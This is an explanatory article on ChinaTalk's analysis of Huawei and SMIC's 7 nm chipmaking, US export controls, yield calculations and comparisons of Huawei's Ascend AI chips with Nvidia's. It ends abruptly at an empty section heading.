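# ChinaTalk's analysis of Huawei, SMIC and Chinese domestic chipmaking

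## ChinaTalk and the basics of advanced chipmaking

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. Jordan Schneider, who studied economics at Peking University and worked at the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater, founded it and edits it with a small staff. By mid-2026 it had more than 75,000 subscribers, according to ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026). It often covers China's attempt to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, especially the chips that train and run AI models. That coverage grew rapidly from September 2023, just after Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made processor of a kind that US export controls were meant to prevent.

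Most of the chip coverage consists of long interviews, published as audio and edited transcripts. Much of the argument comes from two of them, Zhang and Schneider's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (2023), from the weeks after the phone's release, and ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, from October 2025. Guest essays add technical background. In the most useful one, from autumn 2023, an anonymous industry veteran writing as Lithos Graphien explains how chipmakers print circuits. ChinaTalk also publishes translations. Its *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) put Chinese analysts' commentary on the phone beside Schneider's own reading of it.

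In 2026 ChinaTalk's staff began publishing their own estimates. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every AI chip that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled, made or rented. His colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated the total from the computing that Chinese AI models need. Both estimates were about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, though Zakaria's 90 percent range ran from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Zakaria published his code and error ranges, so readers can at least see where he guessed. Interviews are harder to check because a guest can quote a production figure from memory or from a private source.

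### Patel, O'Laughlin and McGuire

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research and forecasts on the chip industry. He follows factories, tool orders and chip designs. He is also closer to ChinaTalk than an ordinary guest. Schneider wrote in September 2023 that he had collaborated on SemiAnalysis's article about the Huawei phone, so that article and ChinaTalk's coverage from the same weeks are not independent sources.

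Doug O'Laughlin, who then wrote the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, joined Patel in the September 2023 conversation. He focused on the companies that make chipmaking machines and on what their sales to China implied about who was using the machines and for what.

Chris McGuire spent a decade as a civil servant at the State Department, served as deputy senior director for technology and national security on President Biden's National Security Council, and returned to the State Department for the first months of the second Trump administration. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He worked on the export controls he defends, so he knows how officials modelled Chinese production and also has a stake in how the controls are judged.

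Patel and McGuire both want the controls tighter, but their assessments of them were nearly opposite. In 2023 Patel said that export licences were "handed out like candy" and that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could get every machine it needed. Two years later McGuire took Huawei's published product plans as proof that the controls were working. Both could have been right at the time, because the rules changed in between.

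ChinaTalk's past donors include Anthropic, an AI developer that has publicly argued for strict chip controls, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

### From design to finished AI chip

Engineers begin a chip in software, where they lay out billions of transistors and the wiring between them. This produces a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip. Nvidia does only this design work and sends the patterns to a foundry (a company that manufactures chips under contract), usually TSMC of Taiwan. Huawei also relies on foundries to make the chips that its subsidiary HiSilicon designs. TSMC made the best of them until 2020, and Huawei has since had to turn to SMIC.

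The foundry builds the chip on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Li (2023) describes the cycle that makes each layer in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. First a machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a substance that changes when light hits it. A scanner then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, a step called lithography. After a developer washes away the exposed resist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film below. The chip factory, or fab, may also fire ions into parts of the silicon to adjust how it conducts electricity. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the ones beneath it to within nanometres.

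Five companies supply most of the machines. ASML makes the scanners. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching machines, and KLA, also American, makes the instruments that measure and inspect each layer. Tokyo Electron of Japan is strong in coating and cleaning. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), such machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs, and Chinese toolmakers have caught up only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. The machines need spare parts, upgrades and visiting engineers for years after they are sold, so a government that controls the supplier keeps some hold over machines already in China.

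When the last layer is finished, the fab tests the individual chips on the wafer, called dies, and a saw cuts them apart. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. Large dies have lower yields than small ones because a single speck in the wrong place can ruin the whole die. AI processors are among the largest dies made.

At this point a phone processor is nearly done, but an AI processor still needs its memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies with vertical connections running through them. The packaging plant places these stacks right beside the processor on a shared base, so that data travels a very short distance over thousands of connections at once. Without HBM, a fast AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China's main hope for a domestic supply is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its leading maker of DRAM, the ordinary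 working memory from which HBM is built. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure at this stage can waste a good processor along with its memory. The number of finished AI chips is therefore limited by whichever runs out first, good processor dies or HBM stacks, and by how many assemblies survive packaging.

### Why 7 nm takes several passes without EUV

Each generation of manufacturing, or process node, has a name in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, though it no longer measures any one feature. How fine a pattern a scanner can print follows from its light and its lens:

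smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ is a factor for how far engineers can push the process before the image blurs. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, called immersion scanners, use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Graphien puts the lowest workable k₁ at 0.27. That gives a resolution of 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or between 38 and 39 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, use 13.5 nm light, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength.

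A 38 nm feature is a single line. A line and the gap beside it take about 77 nm, but the tightest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats roughly every 40 nm, so one DUV exposure cannot print it. Fabs get around this limit with multiple patterning. In its simplest form, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. According to Graphien, a handful of critical layers at 7 nm need three or four passes, which EUV can replace with one. SMIC did not invent the method. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, from the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, points out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products without EUV.

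The extra passes use up machine time. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report arguing for tighter controls, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) counted more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, with about a dozen critical layers that DUV must expose two to four times. They estimated that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours on a wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The extra exposures alone don't explain an increase that large, since exposing a dozen layers two to four times adds only 12 to 36 exposures, or 15 to 45 percent on a base of 80. The difference is probably because many of the 80 steps run on older, simpler scanners and so don't count as immersion hours. Each extra pass also usually requires its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, so the fab needs more machines for those steps as well as more scanners.

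More passes also mean more defective dies. If, for illustration, each pass over a critical layer ruined 1 percent of the dies, printing twelve such layers once each would leave 89 percent working, while printing them three times each would leave 70 percent. The real figures depend heavily on overlay, the positioning error between one pattern and the next, which has to stay within a few nanometres.

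Graphien added to the public discussion by explaining how a fab can overcome much of this by spending more. Fabs normally send a wafer to whichever scanner in a matched group is free, which nearly doubles the overlay error compared with using one machine throughout. A fab willing to accept the inconvenience can keep its critical layers on a single scanner, run it slowly and take more measurements. It can also strip off and reprint any misaligned pattern before etching makes the mistake permanent. If 30 percent of wafers need reprinting, the fab needs about 30 percent more scanners. A foundry competing on price would avoid most of these measures, but SMIC has a customer, Huawei, that cannot go elsewhere.

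### The US controls, 2019 to 2024

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The same year the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV scanners to China. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, so in May 2020 Commerce targeted those orders with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC, whose fabs depend on American machines, stopped supplying Huawei that September. Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020.

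McGuire says Huawei's trouble with AI chips began when it lost access to TSMC. He says that in 2019 Huawei had designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, on paper. If that is right, Huawei's weak point was manufacturing, not design.

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China, not only to listed companies. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, they barred the sale of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. They also restricted machines for making logic chips at 14 nm and below, and for making advanced memory. Graphien found a loophole in the scanner rule, which covered machines with a resolution of 45 nm or finer but calculated resolution with k₁ fixed at 0.35. That gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner, so a machine that prints 38 nm features in practice fell outside the limit. Nvidia stayed within the chip rule by selling Chinese customers the A800 and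 H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower links between chips.

In October 2023 Commerce stopped sales of both and set a stricter limit on arithmetic performance. According to Zakaria, Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth. The October 2023 rules also extended the scanner controls to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm when the buyer was an advanced Chinese fab. Graphien thought this would probably block 7 nm production, but it did not, partly because Chinese firms already had many immersion scanners and kept buying more. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese firms accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024.

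The US Commerce Department put HBM under export controls in December 2024. Until then, Chinese firms could legally buy it abroad, chiefly from South Korea. Since then, they have had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling and whatever CXMT can make. Commerce also restricted more chipmaking machines that month, as well as software that helps older scanners with multiple patterning.

### What the coverage keeps asking

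McGuire measures the result by multiplying the computing power of each chip by the number of chips. A country can make up for weak chips, up to a point, by producing more of them, if its fabs have the capacity. In his count for 2026, Zakaria attributes about 904,000 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a little under a third, to Chinese chip companies. But he sorted the chips by designer, and McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million AI dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so part of that third was manufactured in Taiwan.

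Analysts outside ChinaTalk disagree on what holds China back most. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to the shortage of production lines at SMIC, while the research group Epoch AI considers HBM the tighter limit in the near term. Both shortages bear on whether China can make enough good AI chips on its own, which Schneider and his guests have been asking since 2023.

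## What the Mate 60 Pro showed about SMIC's 7 nm process

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023 and did not say who had made its processor. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary in charge of the export controls, was visiting China at the time. Engineers at TechInsights soon took the phone apart. Its processor, the Kirin 9000S, had a 107 mm² die, almost the same size as the 105 mm² Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process before the sanctions ended those orders.

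Features on the die pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer. To determine which process SMIC had used, the engineers measured the repeating distances between transistor gates, between fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) and between the lowest wires. The distances measured early on were smaller than in SMIC's 14 nm process and larger than in a 5 nm process. A fuller set of measurements matched 7 nm, and TechInsights identified the process as N+2.

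SMIC had used its earlier N+1 process to make a Bitcoin-mining chip, which repeats one simple circuit many times. A phone processor tests a process much more broadly because it has to fit general-purpose cores, graphics, a 5G modem, image processing and plenty of memory on one die. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, the Kirin 9000s was the first commercial product the firm had found with a full system of this kind made on such an advanced Chinese process without EUV.

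None of these measurements reveals the yield. A chip from a shop-bought phone has already passed its tests, however many others failed them.

In ChinaTalk's first response, a 12 September article, Schneider treated the yield as an open question. He guessed that it was "not a complete joke", because Huawei had little to gain from selling a few thousand phones at an enormous loss. But he also thought Huawei might have rushed the launch to persuade Beijing to keep funding advanced chips from a new $40 billion state fund. He noted that Chinese firms had supplied nearly all the phone's components, with the glaring exception of memory from South Korea's SK Hynix, which he hoped came from an old stockpile.

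Schneider also quoted Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, on why the phone might be bad for China. Thompson worried that Chinese leaders would mistake a chip made on foreign machines for proof of independence. China's own scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was still using 248 nm light, a generation behind the 193 nm scanners at SMIC, and needed years of patient investment.

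Schneider was more confident about AI chips. He wrote that designing and making a frontier AI chip differed in degree, not in kind, from what Huawei and SMIC had just done. That is true of the process steps, but the size of the difference depends on the yield, which Patel tried to estimate in the emergency episode later that month.

### Patel's case against a 10 percent yield

Some commentators estimated SMIC's yield at about 10 percent. In the conversation Zhang and Schneider published, Patel gave three reasons to doubt that figure but called all three soft.

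Patel began with a leak that put SMIC's defect density, the number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre, at about twice TSMC's. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) gave the alleged figure as roughly 0.14. Patel called this hearsay, and readers had no way to check it, but the figure can be used in calculations.

He then turned to TechInsights' teardown images, in which the fins and wires looked straight. On a poor process they come out wavy. The straight lines are weak evidence about yield, because the images cover a few tiny areas of a chip that worked, and the specks that ruin dies are so sparse that a cross-section would almost never hit one. They are better evidence of whether the working chips run at the right speed.

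Patel's last and best argument was about chip speed. Parametric yield is the share of working chips that meet their speed and power targets. A company with many substandard chips can lower its pass mark, but then phones of the same model perform differently. Patel gave the example of a Qualcomm processor on a new Samsung process, where two phones with the same chip could differ by as much as 10 percent. Benchmarks that Mate 60 Pro owners posted online showed little variation. Huawei was short of chips and had a strong incentive to lower its pass mark, so the small variation is stronger evidence of good parametric yield. However, these benchmarks exclude dies that never worked, and Patel and his colleagues admitted that they had seen no rigorous test of many phones under the same conditions.

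Their article also compared the A510, a small core designed by the British firm Arm, in the Kirin 9000S and that same Qualcomm processor. Since the core's design is identical in both, any difference should come mostly from manufacturing. The two cores performed about equally for the power they used, even though Samsung's process was nominally 4 nm. This is a good result for SMIC's working chips, although Patel and his colleagues pointed out that Samsung's process was itself a poor one.

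This evidence makes a 10 percent yield hard to believe for a phone chip, but it doesn't establish the actual yield. Dick James of TechInsights thought that yields were probably lower without EUV. Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones* reports that Raimondo told a House hearing her department had no evidence of 7 nm production "at scale". A decent yield would not have contradicted her, since output also depends on how many wafers SMIC can process.

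### Why a good phone chip does not mean cheap AI chips

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one kills a die. The chance that a die escapes is then

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D the defect density. The Kirin 9000S has an area of 1.07 cm². At an illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², the average phone die has 0.214 defects, and 81 percent of dies have none. An AI die of 6.65 cm² on the same wafer has 1.33 defects on average, and only 26 percent come out clean.

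| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1.07 cm² phone die | Yield of a 6.65 cm² AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (about half SMIC's alleged figure) | 93% | 63% |
| 0.14 (SMIC's alleged figure) | 86% | 39% |
| 0.20 (illustrative) | 81% | 26% |
| 0.40 (illustrative) | 65% | 7% |

Random defects alone would reduce the phone chip's yield to 10 percent only if their density were about 2.15 per cm², fifteen times the leaked figure. Patel would therefore still be right about the phone even if the leaked figure were much too low.

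The AI die's yield is much more sensitive to defect density. If the true density were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the phone chip's yield would fall from 81 to 65 percent, which Huawei could absorb and outsiders might never notice. The AI die's yield would fall from 26 to 7 percent. It is therefore hard to tell from phones which density is correct, even though the two have very different implications for AI.

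A working AI die also costs more to make than a working phone die. At 0.2 defects per cm², it uses about 19 times as much wafer, ignoring waste at the wafer's edge, because it is about six times as large and its yield is about a third as high.

Real yields can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies, and an AI processor has many identical cores, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. But the formula doesn't count chips that run too slowly or fail in packaging, which lower the real yield. Patel knew that die size mattered, and described small phone chips as the usual starting point for a new process. He and his colleagues expected SMIC to need about two more years before it could make large AI dies.

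### Level with Intel, five years behind TSMC

In the episode, Patel put SMIC's 7 nm process on a par with Intel 7, the best Intel process in any product on sale in September 2023, so in that sense America and China were level. O'Laughlin added that Intel had struggled for years to get Intel 7 working, while SMIC had managed the equivalent faster and under sanctions.

The comparison with Intel was fair to Intel but misleading about the state of the art. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in April 2018, more than five years before the Mate 60 Pro, and had made over a billion 7 nm chips by August 2020. When the phone came out, TSMC and Samsung were producing 3 and 4 nm chips, as Fortune (2023) noted. American designers such as Nvidia and Apple buy from TSMC, so Intel's troubles did not hold them back. SMIC also had an easier task than the pioneers because it was repeating what others had shown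 to be possible, with help from former TSMC engineers. In their own article, Patel and his colleagues compared SMIC with TSMC's 2018 process and put SMIC "at worst only a handful of years" behind.

They also predicted that, if the controls stayed as they were, Huawei and SMIC would have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by 17 or 18 percent, which they rounded up to 20. This doesn't include the cost of any extra defective dies.

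SMIC's next process, N+3, arrived on that schedule but missed the 2023 density threshold. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, and judged it "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5 nm processes. Patel's firm later measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 13 percent below the threshold. Ahmad, who had co-written the prediction, and Wagner reported the measurement in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) and described N+3 as a third-generation 7 nm process.

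TSMC's closest match to N+3 is N6, an improved 7 nm process with 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC (2019) announced N6 more than six years before Huawei's N+3 phone. Even allowing a year or so between announcement and production, SMIC was no closer to TSMC than it had been in 2023. It had also fallen behind Intel, since N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the high-density version of Intel's 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner also found that one of Apple's low-power cores ran 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt rather than 4.5, though part of that gap comes from Apple's better designs.

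Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro of autumn 2026, did not use a new process. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that reviewers at Geekerwan found two dies bonded face to face, with the computing circuits on N+3 and the cache memory on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint, but SMIC still has to make both dies, and the bond between them has to work.

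Outsiders still have to guess at the yield from indirect signs. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, cites an analyst who reasoned that each die in the Kirin 9050 Pro should yield better than its predecessor because it is smaller. Because Huawei had put the chip only in its most expensive models, the analyst also suspected that the packaging yield was low.

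### Tools, licences and the jigsaw

O'Laughlin explained in the episode how SMIC could easily have bought foreign machines to make chips that the October 2022 rules were meant to stop. Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be, but most of the other equipment works about as well on a 7 nm chip as on an older one. For example, a machine that deposits metal for widely spaced wires can usually do it for closely spaced ones. SMIC could therefore order equipment for its 28 nm lines and install it on a 7 nm line instead.

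Patel thought the Entity List hardly mattered, because new shell companies could place orders and Commerce approved many of the direct ones. He argued that the rules didn't restrict any machine Intel had needed for Intel 7. Applied Materials was doing well from equipment for older kinds of chip, much of it going to China, while TSMC, Intel and Samsung were cutting their spending. O'Laughlin was certain that a meaningful share of such tools had gone into SMIC's 7 nm production. The sales figures fit Patel's and O'Laughlin's views, but they don't identify the fab where a machine ended up.

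The suppliers' engineers might have known. Applied Materials sells service contracts with most of its machines, and its staff tune them for particular jobs. Patel imagined a customer asking for help with copper wiring at 36 nm. No 14 nm process uses wiring that fine, so the request would reveal that the customer was working on a more advanced one. Ahmad and Wagner later measured the tightest wiring on N+2 at about 40 nm, which doesn't affect the argument. Patel left open whether the suppliers didn't know or chose to ignore it. O'Laughlin suggested that local Chinese service teams might not be telling head office.

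Schneider drew a more hopeful conclusion for Washington from the same facts. At a chip-equipment trade show he attended with his guests, he counted perhaps 600 companies, only about four of them Chinese. He said China could not make even 28 nm chips without foreign equipment and support, so the countries supplying them still had plenty of leverage.

Patel used a jigsaw puzzle to explain how to use that leverage. He argued that if one piece of a 200-piece puzzle is missing, China can afford to make it, using the rest as a guide, but that the job becomes impossible if a hundred are missing. He and his colleagues therefore proposed restricting more than a dozen things at once, including immersion scanners, photoresist, measuring instruments and the servicing of machines already in China. The comparison fits EUV, the main missing piece, rather badly. SMIC had worked around the gap with imported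 DUV scanners rather than making a substitute for EUV, and it still had no substitute in 2026.

Douglas Fuller, a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, reached a similar conclusion about licensing. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, called the phone's chip "a direct result of loose licensing". A source close to the American toolmakers told him that Commerce was approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. He also described how SMIC got round the restrictions on its advanced Shanghai fab by ordering machines in the name of older fabs, even machines that only the Shanghai fab could plausibly use, and by obtaining spare parts through outside vendors, one of them beside its Beijing fab. Fuller relied on SemiAnalysis for some of his sales data, so the two accounts overlap, but he conducted his own interviews, with anonymous sources.

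His figures on Chinese toolmakers show that China was replacing the easier chipmaking tools quickly and the harder ones slowly or not at all. At GTA, a Chinese foundry for simpler chips, domestic firms won about 87 percent of the etching-machine business in the first ten months of 2022. At YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, three domestic firms had won about 21 percent in 2021. Chinese scanners had no commercial presence.

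In a letter of 14 September, congressional committee chairs called for action and criticised the Commerce Department's "inability to effectively write and enforce export control rules" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). The revised rules of October 2023 tightened controls on lithography. Their overlay limit covered ASML's 1980Di immersion scanner, which the Dutch limit of 1.5 nm had allowed ASML to ship to China. The United States also lowered the threshold for claiming authority over foreign scanners from 25 percent American content to any American content. Pan and Cao reported in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* that the change would restrict ASML's shipments of the 1980Di to China, its third-largest market.

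Fuller thought the rest of the revision might have made matters worse. The rules now covered equipment "designed for" advanced work rather than equipment "capable of" it, research fabs could still buy equipment, and many spare parts were not controlled. Chinese firms had also bought heavily in the third quarter of 2023, before the Dutch limits took effect. Fuller expected that if Commerce enforced the new rules strictly and servicing stopped, SMIC's machines would degrade until the company fell back to 14 nm, but its N+3 process is evidence that this did not happen.

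### The forecast of A100-class chips

In *Huawei's Breakthrough, the Technical, Industrial and Strategic Implications*, the episode's note on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Schneider (2023) told listeners to expect Chinese AI chips "on par with the A100", which Nvidia had launched in 2020, within two years, or by September 2025. Patel and his colleagues said SMIC would make the chips at 7 nm, in significant volumes, for several designers including Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu.

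The forecast was about right on performance, since Huawei's Ascend 910B roughly matches the A100's arithmetic speed on paper. The prediction about SMIC is much harder to judge. Huawei's sales before the deadline are a poor guide to what SMIC could produce because of the illicit TSMC dies that McGuire describes. Even proof of large volumes would not establish SMIC's yield, because a customer with no other supplier may pay for three or four dies to get one that works.

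Schneider's article also qualified the forecast with "absent tighter export controls", a condition Patel and his colleagues had not included. Commerce tightened the controls the following month, and again in December 2024. Any shortfall at SMIC could therefore be because Patel had overrated the company or because Washington had adopted some of the controls he was asking for.

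## How Huawei's Ascend hardware compares with Nvidia's

Huawei's AI chips are slower than Nvidia's, so Huawei links more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks with optical fibre. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, from April 2025, Patel said the system would outperform the GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack that was then Nvidia's newest product. He thought Huawei would use "2-3x the power to achieve 2-3x the performance", and that China could accept this because it builds power infrastructure more readily than the United States.

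Leon Liao later listed the specifications of both systems in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*. He gives no source for them, but his power figures are within 10 kilowatts of Patel's.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit compute (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
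| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

A petaFLOP/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. On these figures CloudMatrix is faster, as Patel said, but he understated the difference in electricity use. CloudMatrix draws 3.9 times as much power as an Nvidia rack and delivers 1.7 times the compute, so Nvidia's rack delivers about 2.3 times as much compute per watt. Patel's own figures of 550 and 140 kW also give a power ratio of 3.9. A customer free to buy from either company could get 360 petaFLOP/s from two Nvidia racks drawing 290 kW.

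CloudMatrix's lead in compute also depends on the number format. Nvidia's chips run about twice as fast each time the number of bits halves, so one NVL72 rack would reach roughly 360 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to Epoch AI, so CloudMatrix would probably be slower than a single NVL72 for models in that format.

The networking impressed Patel most. Huawei had built its own switches and about 6,000 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. He said Huawei was the first company to sell a transceiver without the most expensive chip, which saves money and power but makes the part somewhat less reliable. He also said that TSMC had made most of the 910C's dies, so CloudMatrix is poor evidence of what SMIC can make, even though it is good evidence of Huawei's engineering.

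### The roadmaps to 2028

In September 2025 Huawei published specifications for its next three generations of AI chips. McGuire compared them with Nvidia's plans in his October interview with ChinaTalk. He concluded that Huawei would not make a chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027, and that Nvidia would release a chip that year 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. He estimated that Nvidia's chips were about four times as powerful as Huawei's at the time of the interview.

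Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists Huawei's figures. The Nvidia figures are Epoch AI's.

| Chip | Launch, as planned in 2025 for Huawei | 4-bit compute (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
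| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 22.0 |

McGuire was right about 16-bit arithmetic, in which the 950 should be slower than the 910C. CloudMatrix's total implies about 0.78 petaFLOP/s for each 910C, while the 950 should reach about 0.5, half its 8-bit speed. But the 950DT is the better chip for customers running models in 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point formats. Both versions of the 950 support those formats, and the 950DT also has 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

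Epoch AI found that Huawei had kept two dies but shrunk each from about 665 to 400 mm², probably to improve yield as production shifted from TSMC to SMIC. McGuire suspected that Huawei had moved to a single die. Epoch AI's example of a phone chip with a 70 percent yield implies about 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, shrinking each AI die would raise its yield from about 18 to 35 percent.

Huawei also made two versions of the 950 for different tasks. The PR version is for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and probably uses cheap, slow memory. The DT version is for generating the answer, which requires the chip to reread the model's stored values for roughly every word, so it gets the scarce HBM.

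The figure of 26, however, now looks too high. It implies an Nvidia chip of about 104 petaFLOP/s at 4-bit precision, which must have been Rubin Ultra, then due in the second half of 2027. Epoch AI reports that Rubin Ultra's larger racks have been delayed until 2028, and now gives a central estimate of 38 petaFLOP/s for the chip.

Huawei has also sped up its release schedule. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that the company now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of its original date. The 960DT's memory specifications have not changed, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

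On these dates, Nvidia's lead in 4-bit compute rises from about 7 times to 17.5 times when Rubin ships, then falls to about 9 times when the 960DT arrives. The lead could narrow further, because *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is double what observers expected. If they expected the 4 petaFLOP/s listed in the 2025 roadmap, Rubin's lead would be a little over four times, about what McGuire saw in 2025.

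Huawei is still years behind Nvidia. The 960DT's planned 8-bit speed of 2 petaFLOP/s only matches that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Even if the 960DT launches on schedule, it is unclear how many Huawei can deliver. The chip also needs faster memory than Nvidia's B300 uses. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that Huawei now designs its own AI memory but has provided few details of how it is produced.

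Huawei's lower price makes up for some of the difference. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia would offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If the $20,000 estimate predates that increase, Nvidia would offer 5.4 times as much compute per dollar.

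### LogicFolding

Huawei can't get much of its planned improvement from smaller transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. Until 2030, Huawei will have to rely mainly on larger dies or more dies per package. After that, it plans to use LogicFolding, its name for splitting a chip's circuits across two or more bonded layers of silicon.

Stacking fits in more transistors and shortens some of the wires, because a signal can move to the layer above instead of crossing the die. Huawei reports that its folded 2026 phone chip is 54 percent denser than its predecessor. It also advertises 41 percent less power use and a 13 percent higher clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that the chip cannot achieve both at once. Huawei measured the power saving while running the chip at a lower speed and voltage.

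An AI chip is much harder than a phone chip to fold into a stack of two dies. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and the heat has to escape through the stack. Larger dies also have lower yields. Epoch AI calculated that if 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies were good, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would be good at the same defect density. Both dies in a stack have to work, so about half the phone stacks would be good, compared with only 1 or 2 percent of the large ones. This assumes that Huawei bonds dies without testing them first. Testing them and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of the extra loss, though Huawei would still have to throw away the bad dies.

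Huawei's first folded Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Two such layers would hold nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as an unfolded Ascend made on N+4.

### Two countries with equal compute

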